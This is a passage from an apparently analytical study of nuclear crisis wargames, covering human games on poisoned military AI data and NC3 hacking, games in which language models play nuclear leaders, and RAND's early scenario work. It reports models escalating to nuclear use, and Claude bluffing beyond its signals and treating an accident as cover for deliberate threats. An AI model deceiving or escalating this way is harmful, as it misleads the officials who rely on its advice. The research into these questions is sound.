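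Data poisoning was a major fear throughout, most of all when leaders depended on a single system fed by merged data. Players worried that leaders who doubted such a system might reject its correct outputs and accept its wrong ones. Some wanted to go back to the last dataset they could trust, and asked whether this was technically possible. Blue's two endings also differ in whether it can do this, which depends on whether it has kept a clean copy.

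Even so, players were often willing to leave the systems on during the crisis to measure their accuracy. Some would test a system but not use it. That distinction could be hard to maintain, because a leader who sees a warning from a system being tested still knows about the warning. One technical expert suggested a more workable rule, which was to ask what the output is for. An error does less harm if officials treat a suggested attack as an idea to check than if they treat matching output from the software as proof.

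Players had few objections to "CasX", targeting software meant to reduce casualties. A second targeting program, "DialY", analysed the risk of escalation and was far more controversial. Some players thought DialY would suit ordinary battlefield decisions better than nuclear ones.

The AI researchers doubted that the systems in the exercise were realistic. The policy experts did not notice this problem but also distrusted the systems, because they found them hard to understand. The researchers took "explainable" to refer to technical methods for making a model's workings visible, while policymakers often took it to mean that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without the researchers, because they knew which questions to ask. If only policy experts have found a scenario convincing,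 it may contain a system that could not exist, which is another reason to have specialists review it before anyone plays.

The findings record what people said in discussion. Wehsener and colleagues do not measure how much more the players trusted human sources, and suggest this for further study. What people say about trust also may not match what they do. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people followed an automated aid even when better evidence contradicted it.

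As Rautenbach points out, the exercise was not an experiment. Nobody played the same crisis without AI, so the exercise cannot show that distrust of AI changed any decision. It also cannot separate the effect of merging the data from that of a worsening crisis, because the level of conflict changed along with the technology.

### A controlled game about hacking nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a much more controlled design. Their game included no AI system. It dealt with hacking of NC3, and it tested three competing ideas about new technology:

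- Uncertainty about a weakness makes a state afraid, so it strikes first.
- Uncertainty makes a state hold back.
- Overconfidence in a new capability makes a state more aggressive.

Over about two years, 580 people played in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong, nuclear-armed "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

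The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: cyber access to Other State's NC3, a weakness in its own NC3, both, or neither. The access would probably work and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The description of the weakness used nearly the same words, with the roles reversed. Every team received one sheet about access and one about weakness, even if a sheet only said there was none. Each team then wrote a plan, choosing from 16 listed actions, and each player filled in a survey.

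| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber access, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Access only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weakness only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of the 97 teams did, and all nine had cyber access. About half the teams had access, so if access made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it is roughly 1 in 512. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to two or three teams. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario amounts to about six teams out of 115, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

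Players had a lot of faith in the cyber access. More than 30 per cent of the teams without it wrote it into their plans for the second scenario anyway. Many players also thought using it was less escalatory than other attacks because it was covert. In the same scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, meaning an attempt to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use only a cyberattack, 19 planned to combine one with other means, such as air strikes, and four planned no cyberattack. The game's design explains part of this pattern, because using the access is itself a counterforce attack. The 19 combined campaigns are better evidence that access encouraged teams to attack in other ways.

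The weakness did not push teams towards striking first. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some teams responded by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch, or by automating retaliation. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the only attack was a successful hack of its NC3. These measures make an accidental launch more likely, although the people who order them may see them as cautious.

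Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hack stronger than a real one would probably be, so that if even this hack had no effect, they could say real hacks would not matter much either. That reasoning works for a result of no effect but less well for the effect they found, since weaker, more realistic access might not have made anyone so confident.

The finding about restraint has a different problem, which is that the game did not test a partial weakness. Some players held back because they thought their nuclear weapons would not work. A partial weakness might leave leaders afraid of losing their weapons but still able to fire them.

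The players' choices did not change what happened next, although the designers call the exercise a wargame. No live opponent responded, and every team started the second scenario from the same position. This let the researchers compare teams directly, but Reddie and colleagues think it mutes the consequences of players' actions and may make players less engaged. Schneider and colleagues were somewhat reassured because many teams' plans included what they would do if Other State reacted in a certain way. Seventy-one per cent of the players were American, and only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

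### Controlled games that include AI

Two other games come closer to Blue's problem. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president during a confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and its crew's level of training. Neither measurably changed the teams' choices. In the second part, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and its response affected the teams' recommendations. The experts seem to have paid more attention to the rival's behaviour than to the quality of their own technology. With 48 teams, however, the game could easily have missed a modest effect of accuracy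 or training.

In a 2023 game, CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, faced a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the other did not know. The rival escalated over three rounds, following a script the players had not seen.

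Most comparisons, including those of the players' estimates of nuclear risk, showed no statistically significant difference. The exception came in the third round, after large conventional attacks. Players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response, while those who did know preferred limited strikes.

The game could not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, although CSIS presents its results as evidence that it is not. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the results cannot show how players would have responded to a rival without it. The groups were also very small, with 14 or 15 people in each. By a standard calculation, a game of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between groups only if it is about as large as 25 per cent against 75 per cent. The members of each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive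 player could have influenced many of the answers. CSIS calls for more players and more conditions. The stronger response in the third round is worth testing in a larger game.

### Whether players behave as leaders would

Strategists already disputed during the Cold War whether players in wargames behave as real leaders would, and nobody can settle the question by comparing a game with a real nuclear war. Panda and Reddie suspect that wargame data overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal. They suspect the same of governments' public statements, which have to sound resolute to deter. In private, officials and experts often discuss the limits of such threats. Players who know nuclear strategy mainly from public sources may therefore act tougher than real leaders would.

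The choice of players could add to the problem. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that surveys find alarmingly high public support for nuclear use, and that this support shifts easily. Logan argues that the public differs from national security elites partly because most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. If so, a game may be less misleading than a survey, since players spend hours reading and arguing about the subject. But in the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, teams with a nuclear expert were no more restrained than teams without one. Six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without, though these numbers are too small to show that experts are more aggressive.

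Games seem to hold people's attention. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to online players and survey respondents, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 per cent of the survey group. Playing in teams also reproduces some of the ways governments make decisions. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". Rautenbach says more broadly that people in wargames act more like their real counterparts than people in surveys do. However, attention and teamwork are only part of what leaders experience, and players do not have to live with having lost a city.

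If every player is somewhat too willing to use force, the percentages will be wrong, but the difference between two groups may still be roughly right. The comparison becomes unreliable when something the game lacks, such as fear, matters more in one condition than in the other. The idea that a weakness leads states to strike first depends on fear, which a game in a conference room can reproduce only faintly. Overconfidence doesn't require real danger, and a game may even encourage it. The finding that access emboldened players is therefore easier to believe than the finding that weakness did not frighten them into attacking.

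### Blue's crisis as a two-condition game

Blue's analysts can now turn their question into a controlled game. In one condition Blue suspects poisoning, and in the other it does not. The border crisis, Red's behaviour and the positions of the trucks on the screen are the same in both. The analysts could make the other choices like this:

| Choice | In Blue's game | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Teams of five current or former officials, including one person who understands AI | That person may ask questions that change the team's decision, so every team needs one |
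| Invitation | A general "international crisis game" | Players who expect poisoning will look for it |
| Countries | Fictional | Players should respond to the report and not to a real rival |
| Red's moves | The same script for every team | A difference between teams then cannot come from Red |
| Backup | No clean copy | A team that could switch to one would no longer face the problem |
| Answers | A menu of actions, with written reasons | The menu allows comparison, and the reasons show whether the tracking picture mattered |

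Each team receives a one-page note from Blue's technicians. In the first condition, the technicians report that they have found training records whose origin they cannot trace, and that they do not know which trucks are affected. In the second, a note of the same length covers routine maintenance and does not mention the data. This second note should not say that the technicians have checked the data and found nothing wrong, because that would make these teams more confident than usual. The game would then compare doubt with reassurance instead of with ordinary confidence.

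The analysts should record separately the three actions that would count against Blue's policy (raising the alert level, moving weapons and striking), because earlier work gives reasons to expect different results for each. According to CSET's discovery pathway, teams that suspect poisoning should be more likely to act, out of fear that an attack has begun. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggests that they should be less likely to strike. Blue's tracking system resembles the cyber access in that game, since it helps Blue attack Red's nuclear forces, and doubt about it should make Blue less confident. Both could be right, since teams that suspect poisoning might send more aircraft to search for the trucks but order fewer strikes on them.

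The second condition also helps analysts avoid wrongly attributing the teams' decisions to suspected poisoning. If half the teams that suspect poisoning send armed aircraft to the border, and half the other teams do too, the cause must be something the two conditions share, such as the crisis itself or Blue's ability to see Red's missiles.

The game needs many players. Suppose 30 per cent of teams move weapons when they have no reason to doubt the data, and suspicion doubles this to 60 per cent. The analysts would need about 42 teams in each condition, or 420 people, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. If they can find only a dozen teams, they should still run the game, but report the teams' reasoning and leave out the percentages.

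Because Red follows a script, this game cannot show how Red would interpret Blue's aircraft. The analysts could recruit a second set of players to act as Red's leaders, show them the moves that Blue's teams chose most often, and ask what they think Blue is about to do. The analysts would not tell these players that Blue doubts its data.

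## Playing the scenario with language models

Each new variation of Blue's game would need hundreds more human players, but a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times in a few hours and write out its reasons each time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, consider control the main advantage over human players. An experimenter can specify what a player knows and who it is supposed to be, then change one detail and run the game again.

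*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses this control to change only the language of the prompt. The model advises Alpha, one of two invented countries competing for a resource and the only one with nuclear weapons. Nine rounds of rising pressure are fixed in advance, and the model chooses only the tenth move, which can be a nuclear launch. Some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

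The interpretation of this result depends on what the model represents. If the model stands in for a human leader, the result is a reason to distrust the method, because it reflects a quirk of the software and not how Japanese-speaking leaders behave. If the model represents a decision-support system, the result is useful, because two allied headquarters could get different advice about the same crisis. Much of the dispute about these games comes from confusing the two uses.

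### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, in 21 games. Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while Beta has a larger army and a leader who takes more risks. The crises included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance and fear of a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

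In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do (its signal) and separately chose what to do (its action) from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

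At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen. No model made even a minimal concession.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
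|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than that of the other models. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and lost to both rivals, but it used them in every game that had one. Because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

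The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well but sometimes misread their motives. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. When it moved up to the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that Claude might be deceiving it.

Payne also describes catastrophic misjudgements near deadlines, but one of the examples is weaker than it looks. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but predicted only another threat. This was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen, which was a final nuclear warning. The accident rule turned the warning into an attack, and all-out nuclear war followed.

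Of the events in Payne's games, those accidents most resemble an attack on a military system, because one side does something its leader did not order and the other side cannot tell that. Claude repeatedly reasoned that its own accident gave it cover for deliberate nuclear threats. In Blue's stray-drones case, Red would likewise have to consider that Blue might exploit an intrusion it had not caused.

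The rules rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a five-point lead won the game. In one game, Claude was ahead by almost four points near the deadline when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won outright. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a secure second strike did little to stop a player from winning with a first strike. The 95 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence about strategic stability. The rules did not force anyone to escalate, however, and when GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance crisis, 40 turns passed without nuclear use.

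### The 2024 studies and newer models

Payne's results seemed to confirm earlier ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models play eight nations at once. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes each simulation as starting with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. The worst model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

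Lamparth and colleagues ran their Taiwan Strait crisis scenario with both language models and human experts. The models' and experts' responses agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also varied by model.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the broadest test of newer ones. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts, and each model had to recommend an action. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats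 in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

These models look far more restrained than Payne's, but the two studies count different things. Each question in the benchmark stands alone, so it is not a wargame as Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) define the term in *Shall We Play a Game?*. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions across the two sides. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about half of such games would include it (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). That accounts for part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent. The rest must come from differences such as the models' versions, the rules and the pressure that builds up during a game.

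Findings about particular countries have also varied between studies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier comparison in which models acted most aggressively when playing states such as the United States. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or use least often for the United States (10 per cent of answers) and most often for North Korea (31 per cent). The researchers do not call this bias, because the models drew on the states' differing nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China, for example, mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

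### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected their game to escalate as Payne's had. In the game, Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute, were in a military crisis. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

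League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot prove this. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no menu. But comparing their second and third versions is informative, because the main change between them was the instruction to Red.

Panda and Reddie look for the cause in the models' training text. The best-known writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and little of it explains how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. This could explain why Payne's models never conceded anything, but a rule under which the less aggressive side loses ground could also explain it.

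Training from human feedback may also affect escalation, probably by restraining it. Payne hypothesizes that this training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overcame the effect. Panda and Reddie read Payne as suggesting nearly the opposite, that the training makes models prone to escalate. The 2024 result fits Payne's hypothesis better, since the model without such training escalated most.

Some of the behaviour comes straight from the prompt. Payne treats Gemini's unpredictability as a feature of the model, but the phrase Gemini used for its own style, "intuitive with bravado", appears in the profile of Beta's leader that Payne supplied. The profile cannot explain everything, because Payne had every model play both sides and reports that their distinctive habits persisted. But the models' descriptions of themselves are less revealing if they can repeat the prompt.

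The referee is another possible cause of escalation. Payne's software calculated results with a formula, but when players can make any move they like, a referee has to judge what each move achieves. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a game in which a language model compared the two teams' plans and recommended an outcome. The staff deliberately gave it no criteria, and it used three of its own, including how well a plan balanced risk against decisiveness. A referee that favours decisive plans could teach players that bold moves succeed, and an analyst might then blame the players for the escalation.

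League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. It would compare free moves with moves chosen from a menu, and goals the players choose with goals set by the game, over a few hundred runs. Also comparing two kinds of referee would double the number of conditions from four to eight, which would still be cheap to run with language models. A later study would have to repeat the experiment with other models, because testing a single model cannot show how its training affected the results.

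### Models as stand-ins for leaders

Panda and Reddie think that games played only by language models provide data about language models rather than human crises. In their view, researchers who use such games to find the best nuclear strategy have misunderstood wargames, which exist to study human judgement under pressure. They would rather have models write background material, check a scenario for contradictions and suggest how an adversary might respond, while people make the decisions.

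Others see more potential. Payne argues that models could play thousands of games to test deterrence and alliances, provided researchers first establish where the models reason as people do. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, also expects AI to help people understand how conflicts escalate, but would not let it decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds little of use in games between abstract states. It instead gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then uses it to explore specific conflicts, such as one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. The stated aim is to explore such conflicts, not to predict them.

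Using models to explore possible routes to war is easier to defend than using them to predict what leaders would do. If a model finds a route that Blue's analysts had overlooked, they can check each step themselves, regardless of whether a person or a machine thought of it. But how often a model takes that route is weak evidence of how often leaders would. Giving the model lessons from earlier exercises makes it better informed but less independent, since it may only return routes that people had already found.

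Several weaknesses limit what models can show about leaders, and more runs do not remove them:

- **Shared bias.** Every copy of a model has the same leanings. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak again and again on a rigged scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.
- **Recitation.** In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. A model that repeats history is of little use for studying a crisis that has never occurred.
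- **Flat characters.** Lamparth and colleagues found that models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. Simulated team members also hardly interacted in discussion, so a model tells researchers little about how a cabinet argues.
- **Unreliable reasons.** Payne made models write their assessments before they chose, so the reasons were not invented afterwards. Even so, GPT-5.2 often recognized that opponents were exploiting its restraint and then held back again. What a model writes may not be what determines its choice.

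Human players have biases too, and League and Dawson think models should be judged against human play rather than perfection. That requires people and models to play the same game. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues do, and they found that people and models agreed on only half the actions.

### Models as the system under test

The objection that models are not people does not apply when a study is about a model that advises people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not let language models decide on nuclear strikes, partly because opponents could manipulate the data the models receive. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of commitment to human control. But opponents could also manipulate the data given to a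 model that only advises.

Inconsistent answers are a weakness when a language model stands in for leaders, but can be a finding when the model is studied as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. A researcher using models as stand-ins for leaders can average such differences, and human teams vary as well. But if officers used a model as an adviser, two of them could ask the same question and only one be advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

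A model can be consistent without giving safe advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. Mistakes may be harder to notice when a model repeats them every time than when its answers contradict each other.

The benchmark is only a first step towards testing an adviser. Its options did not include asking for more information or contacting the other side privately, which are the responses Blue would most want from a system with doubtful data. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. A military would also connect a model to its own documents, instructions and software, which could change the model's behaviour, so Jensen and colleagues recommend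 testing the complete system. Neither they nor Payne deliberately corrupted the information their models received, so their studies do not show how corrupted information would affect a model's advice, which is the main question in most attack scenarios.

### Two tests for Blue

Blue's analysts can use language models in both ways, as long as they keep the results separate. In the first test, models play Blue's leaders. The running example ended calmly because only four trucks were missing, so the analysts could run the crisis with 4, 10, 20 and 40 missing trucks, 100 times each on three different models, for 1,200 runs in total. The models should describe their moves in their own words, be able to wait or telephone Red, and earn no points for territory.

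Suppose all three models start sending armed aircraft once somewhere between 10 and 20 trucks are missing. The analysts could then try numbers in that range first with their few human teams, though the result would not show that real leaders would do the same. If each model starts sending them at a different number, the analysts have learned only about the models and should choose the numbers some other way.

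In the second test, a model plays the software that summarizes the tracking picture for Blue's leaders. The analysts prepare the picture themselves, so they know exactly what is wrong with it. They vary whether trucks are missing and whether the model receives the technicians' warning about untraceable training records:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate picture** | How does the system normally report? | Does suspicion alone change its advice? |
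| **Some trucks missing** | Does it notice conflicts with other reports? | Does it pass on the warning and lower its confidence? |

For each summary, the analysts record whether it mentions the suspect records, how much confidence it expresses, and whether it recommends checking the data before moving weapons. The top right cell matters as much as the bottom row, because if the system stops relying on an accurate picture after any warning, a third party could disable it just by leaving signs of tampering.

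The analysts should then give the summaries to human teams, because the effect on leaders depends on how people read the advice. If the system leaves out the technicians' warning, the teams may move weapons without knowing that anyone doubted the data.

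## What scenarios did in nuclear strategy

Nobody can compare the results of Blue's games with a real attack on a military AI system, but Blue's analysts can check the assumptions behind older scenarios. American strategists have used scenarios to study nuclear war since the early 1950s, and evidence from archives, later weapons and former officials has since shown which of their assumptions were sound.

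### The air-base study

In the summer of 1951, RAND began studying where the US Air Force should base its nuclear bombers. A team led by Albert Wohlstetter asked which set of bases would leave the most striking power if the Soviet Union attacked the bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from the system the Air Force had planned for 1956. It consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 bombers, which could hit targets up to 1,750 nautical miles from their base. The Air Force planned to keep most bombers on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. Because these bases were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, it planned to move the bombers to about 70 bases overseas when war began.

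The team compared this plan with alternatives, assuming each time that Soviet forces attacked the bombers while they were carrying out their mission.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| The original plan | Most of the force suffers serious damage on the ground |
| Overseas operating bases with better defences | Losses fall, but the bombers remain more exposed than in any system based in the United States |
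| American bases, with refuelling in the air | The bombers are safer, but tankers cost so much that total striking power falls drastically |
| American bases, with refuelling on the ground overseas | Bombers spend little time on exposed bases, and the force can destroy the most targets |

The comparison showed that abandoning overseas bases would sacrifice more striking power than it saved, and that it was better to keep many of the same places and use them differently. A single story about a Soviet attack would have shown only that the bases were dangerous, and a reader might have concluded that the Air Force should abandon them. Some readers of the comparison still missed the case for keeping bases. In a reply printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wohlstetter had to assure an Air Force general that he considered overseas bases indispensable.

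The team could also compare the options without estimating how likely a Soviet attack was. They could vary the strength of the attack and see whether the ranking changed. Overseas operating bases did sharply worse as Soviet weapons improved, so choosing them meant assuming that those weapons would stay few and poor.

A follow-up, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), tested the planned forces against many different Soviet attacks. It generally assumed fewer Soviet weapons than intelligence estimates did, and better US defences than tests suggested. Even so, it found that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent a sizeable retaliation. This conclusion is stronger because the assumptions made it harder to reach. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by contrast, assumed an unrealistically powerful hack, which made its conclusion easier to reach.

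RAND recommended about fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, faster evacuation, shelters and spare airfields. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of the planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The analysts found this spending vital at every size of force they studied, though they did not try to settle how many bombers the country needed.

The scenarios also showed why official war games had been so reassuring. In those games, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but never prevented a devastating counterattack. The designers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance, and they often sent Soviet bombers into the strongest defences to give the defenders practice, although a real attacker would go around those defences. The games therefore did not measure how the US force would do against what RAND called "a sensible, uncooperative enemy."

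Blue's game has a similar weakness, because the technicians always find the suspect records during the crisis. An attacker who wanted Blue to find them might choose a worse moment for Blue, such as an hour before a deadline. The analysts should let the attacker's player choose the timing in some runs.

Later evidence about the air-base study is mixed. The Soviet Union built far fewer long-range bombers than American intelligence expected in the mid-1950s, and it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1961. The danger was therefore smaller than officials believed, although bombers parked close together in the open were easy to destroy. The study's influence is hard to measure because the Air Force was already changing its plan when the full report appeared.

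The solution did not last long, and its inventors knew it would not. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences they recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against ballistic missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They began work on other defences before publishing the full report on the first ones.

Blue's analysts can make a similar comparison on a small scale by running three possible purchases (a clean backup of the tracking system, an independent sensor and a secure telephone line to Red) through all six cases from the selection grid. The backup would help when Blue suspects poisoning but not with a false launch warning. The telephone line might help with the stray drones, if Red believed Blue. A purchase that helps in several cases may be better than one that solves only the most frightening case.

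### Kahn's wars and Schelling's accidents

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, popularized the word "scenario" for an imagined war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he estimated how long the American economy would take to recover from wars of different sizes, from one year after 2 million deaths to a century after 160 million. Kahn wanted readers to see that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and that shelters and other preparations could therefore matter.

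Kahn's estimates of recovery time depended on his having included everything that would slow a recovery. In 1983 a group of scientists that included Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth. Researchers still dispute how severe the cooling would be, but Kahn's estimates left it out. His general point that more deaths mean a slower recovery still holds, but his estimates of the number of years are unreliable.

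In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described conflict between nuclear powers as a ladder of 44 steps, from a minor crisis to all-out war. The ladder gave strategists a shared vocabulary. The 30 options in Payne's games with language models form a similar scale. However, a leader who moves up one step to send a limited message assumes that the opponent sees the same ladder.

Thomas Schelling used scenarios to study accidental war. His 1960 article "Meteors, Mischief, and War" examined novels about it, including *Red Alert*, which Stanley Kubrick later turned into *Dr. Strangelove*. He was mainly interested in what happens after the accident. A meteor or a disobedient officer does not start a nuclear war unless somebody decides to launch missiles in response, and leaders are most likely to do that if they think they will lose their weapons by waiting. So besides preventing accidents, governments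 can reduce the risk of war by protecting their missiles well enough that leaders can wait while someone checks what happened.

Later false alarms are consistent with this argument. In November 1979, data from an exercise scenario reached the live displays of the American warning system, which showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. But this alarm happened outside a serious crisis, so it does not show that frightened leaders would have waited for the check.

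### Levine and Schelling on what a game can show

RAND's first political and military games showed early on how much results depend on the people involved. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two RAND divisions built rival games in the 1950s. Players were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' game but held back in the social scientists' game. Someone who had seen only one of these games could have drawn a confident conclusion about nuclear war that the other would have called into question.

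In 1964 three RAND researchers, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones, argued about the value of such games in drafts circulated by internal mail. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and had the exchange reprinted. Levine was involved in gaming himself, as a RAND memorandum on three simulated European crises thanks him among the people who took part in or contributed to the games.

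In the exchange published as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), Levine objected that the crisis in a game departs from real events and that the players lack the character and experience of the leaders they represent. Players may also come to believe that the crisis they played through is likely, because they never experienced the alternatives. His main fear was that officials would probably read a game as a confirmed conclusion if the write-up sounded like one, even if the game had no value as evidence.

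In response to the criticism that scenarios relied on invented history, Jones proposed that designers start from current events and add only future equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the Greek-Turkish dispute over Cyprus to last, and both led to wars within ten years. This supports his choice of settings, but it does not show that players would have behaved as the real governments did.

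Schelling's defence of games was more ambitious. He thought a game needs at least two groups that decide separately, and none may know everything the others know or plan. Such groups can misunderstand each other, which an analyst working alone cannot do. He compared the analyst to an artist who hides a face in a drawing. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there and cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the drawing to someone else.

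*Thomas Schelling* (2020), a blog post about Schelling's work on games, quotes his claim that nobody can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". An analyst working alone therefore cannot find every gap in a scenario by thinking harder.

Levine and Schelling were partly talking about different kinds of claim. Suppose Blue sends its aircraft to search for missing trucks, and a team playing Red takes this for the start of an attack. One game can show that informed people can misread the signal but, like Johnson's stories, it cannot show how often Red's real leaders would. Levine's warning applies to claims about frequency. Schelling's argument also applies only to games with two independent sides, so it does not support Blue's main game, in which Red follows a script.

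Levine worried that officials would trust games too much, but officials can also ignore them. In the 1960s, officials including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, played the Sigma games about deeper American involvement in Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution, the games projected that bombing would fail and that the United States would face a long and costly war, yet there is little evidence that this influenced policy. The players were right, but one success does not show that games are usually right, and people remember the games that came true better than those that did not.

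There is better evidence that games supplied ideas. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a game in 1961. The leaflet is promotional and repeats the myth that the hotline was a red telephone, when the original link carried typed messages. The two governments set up the link only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slowly their messages travelled. If the idea did come from the game, it was useful because officials could judge it on its merits, regardless of what had happened in the game.

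### The window of vulnerability

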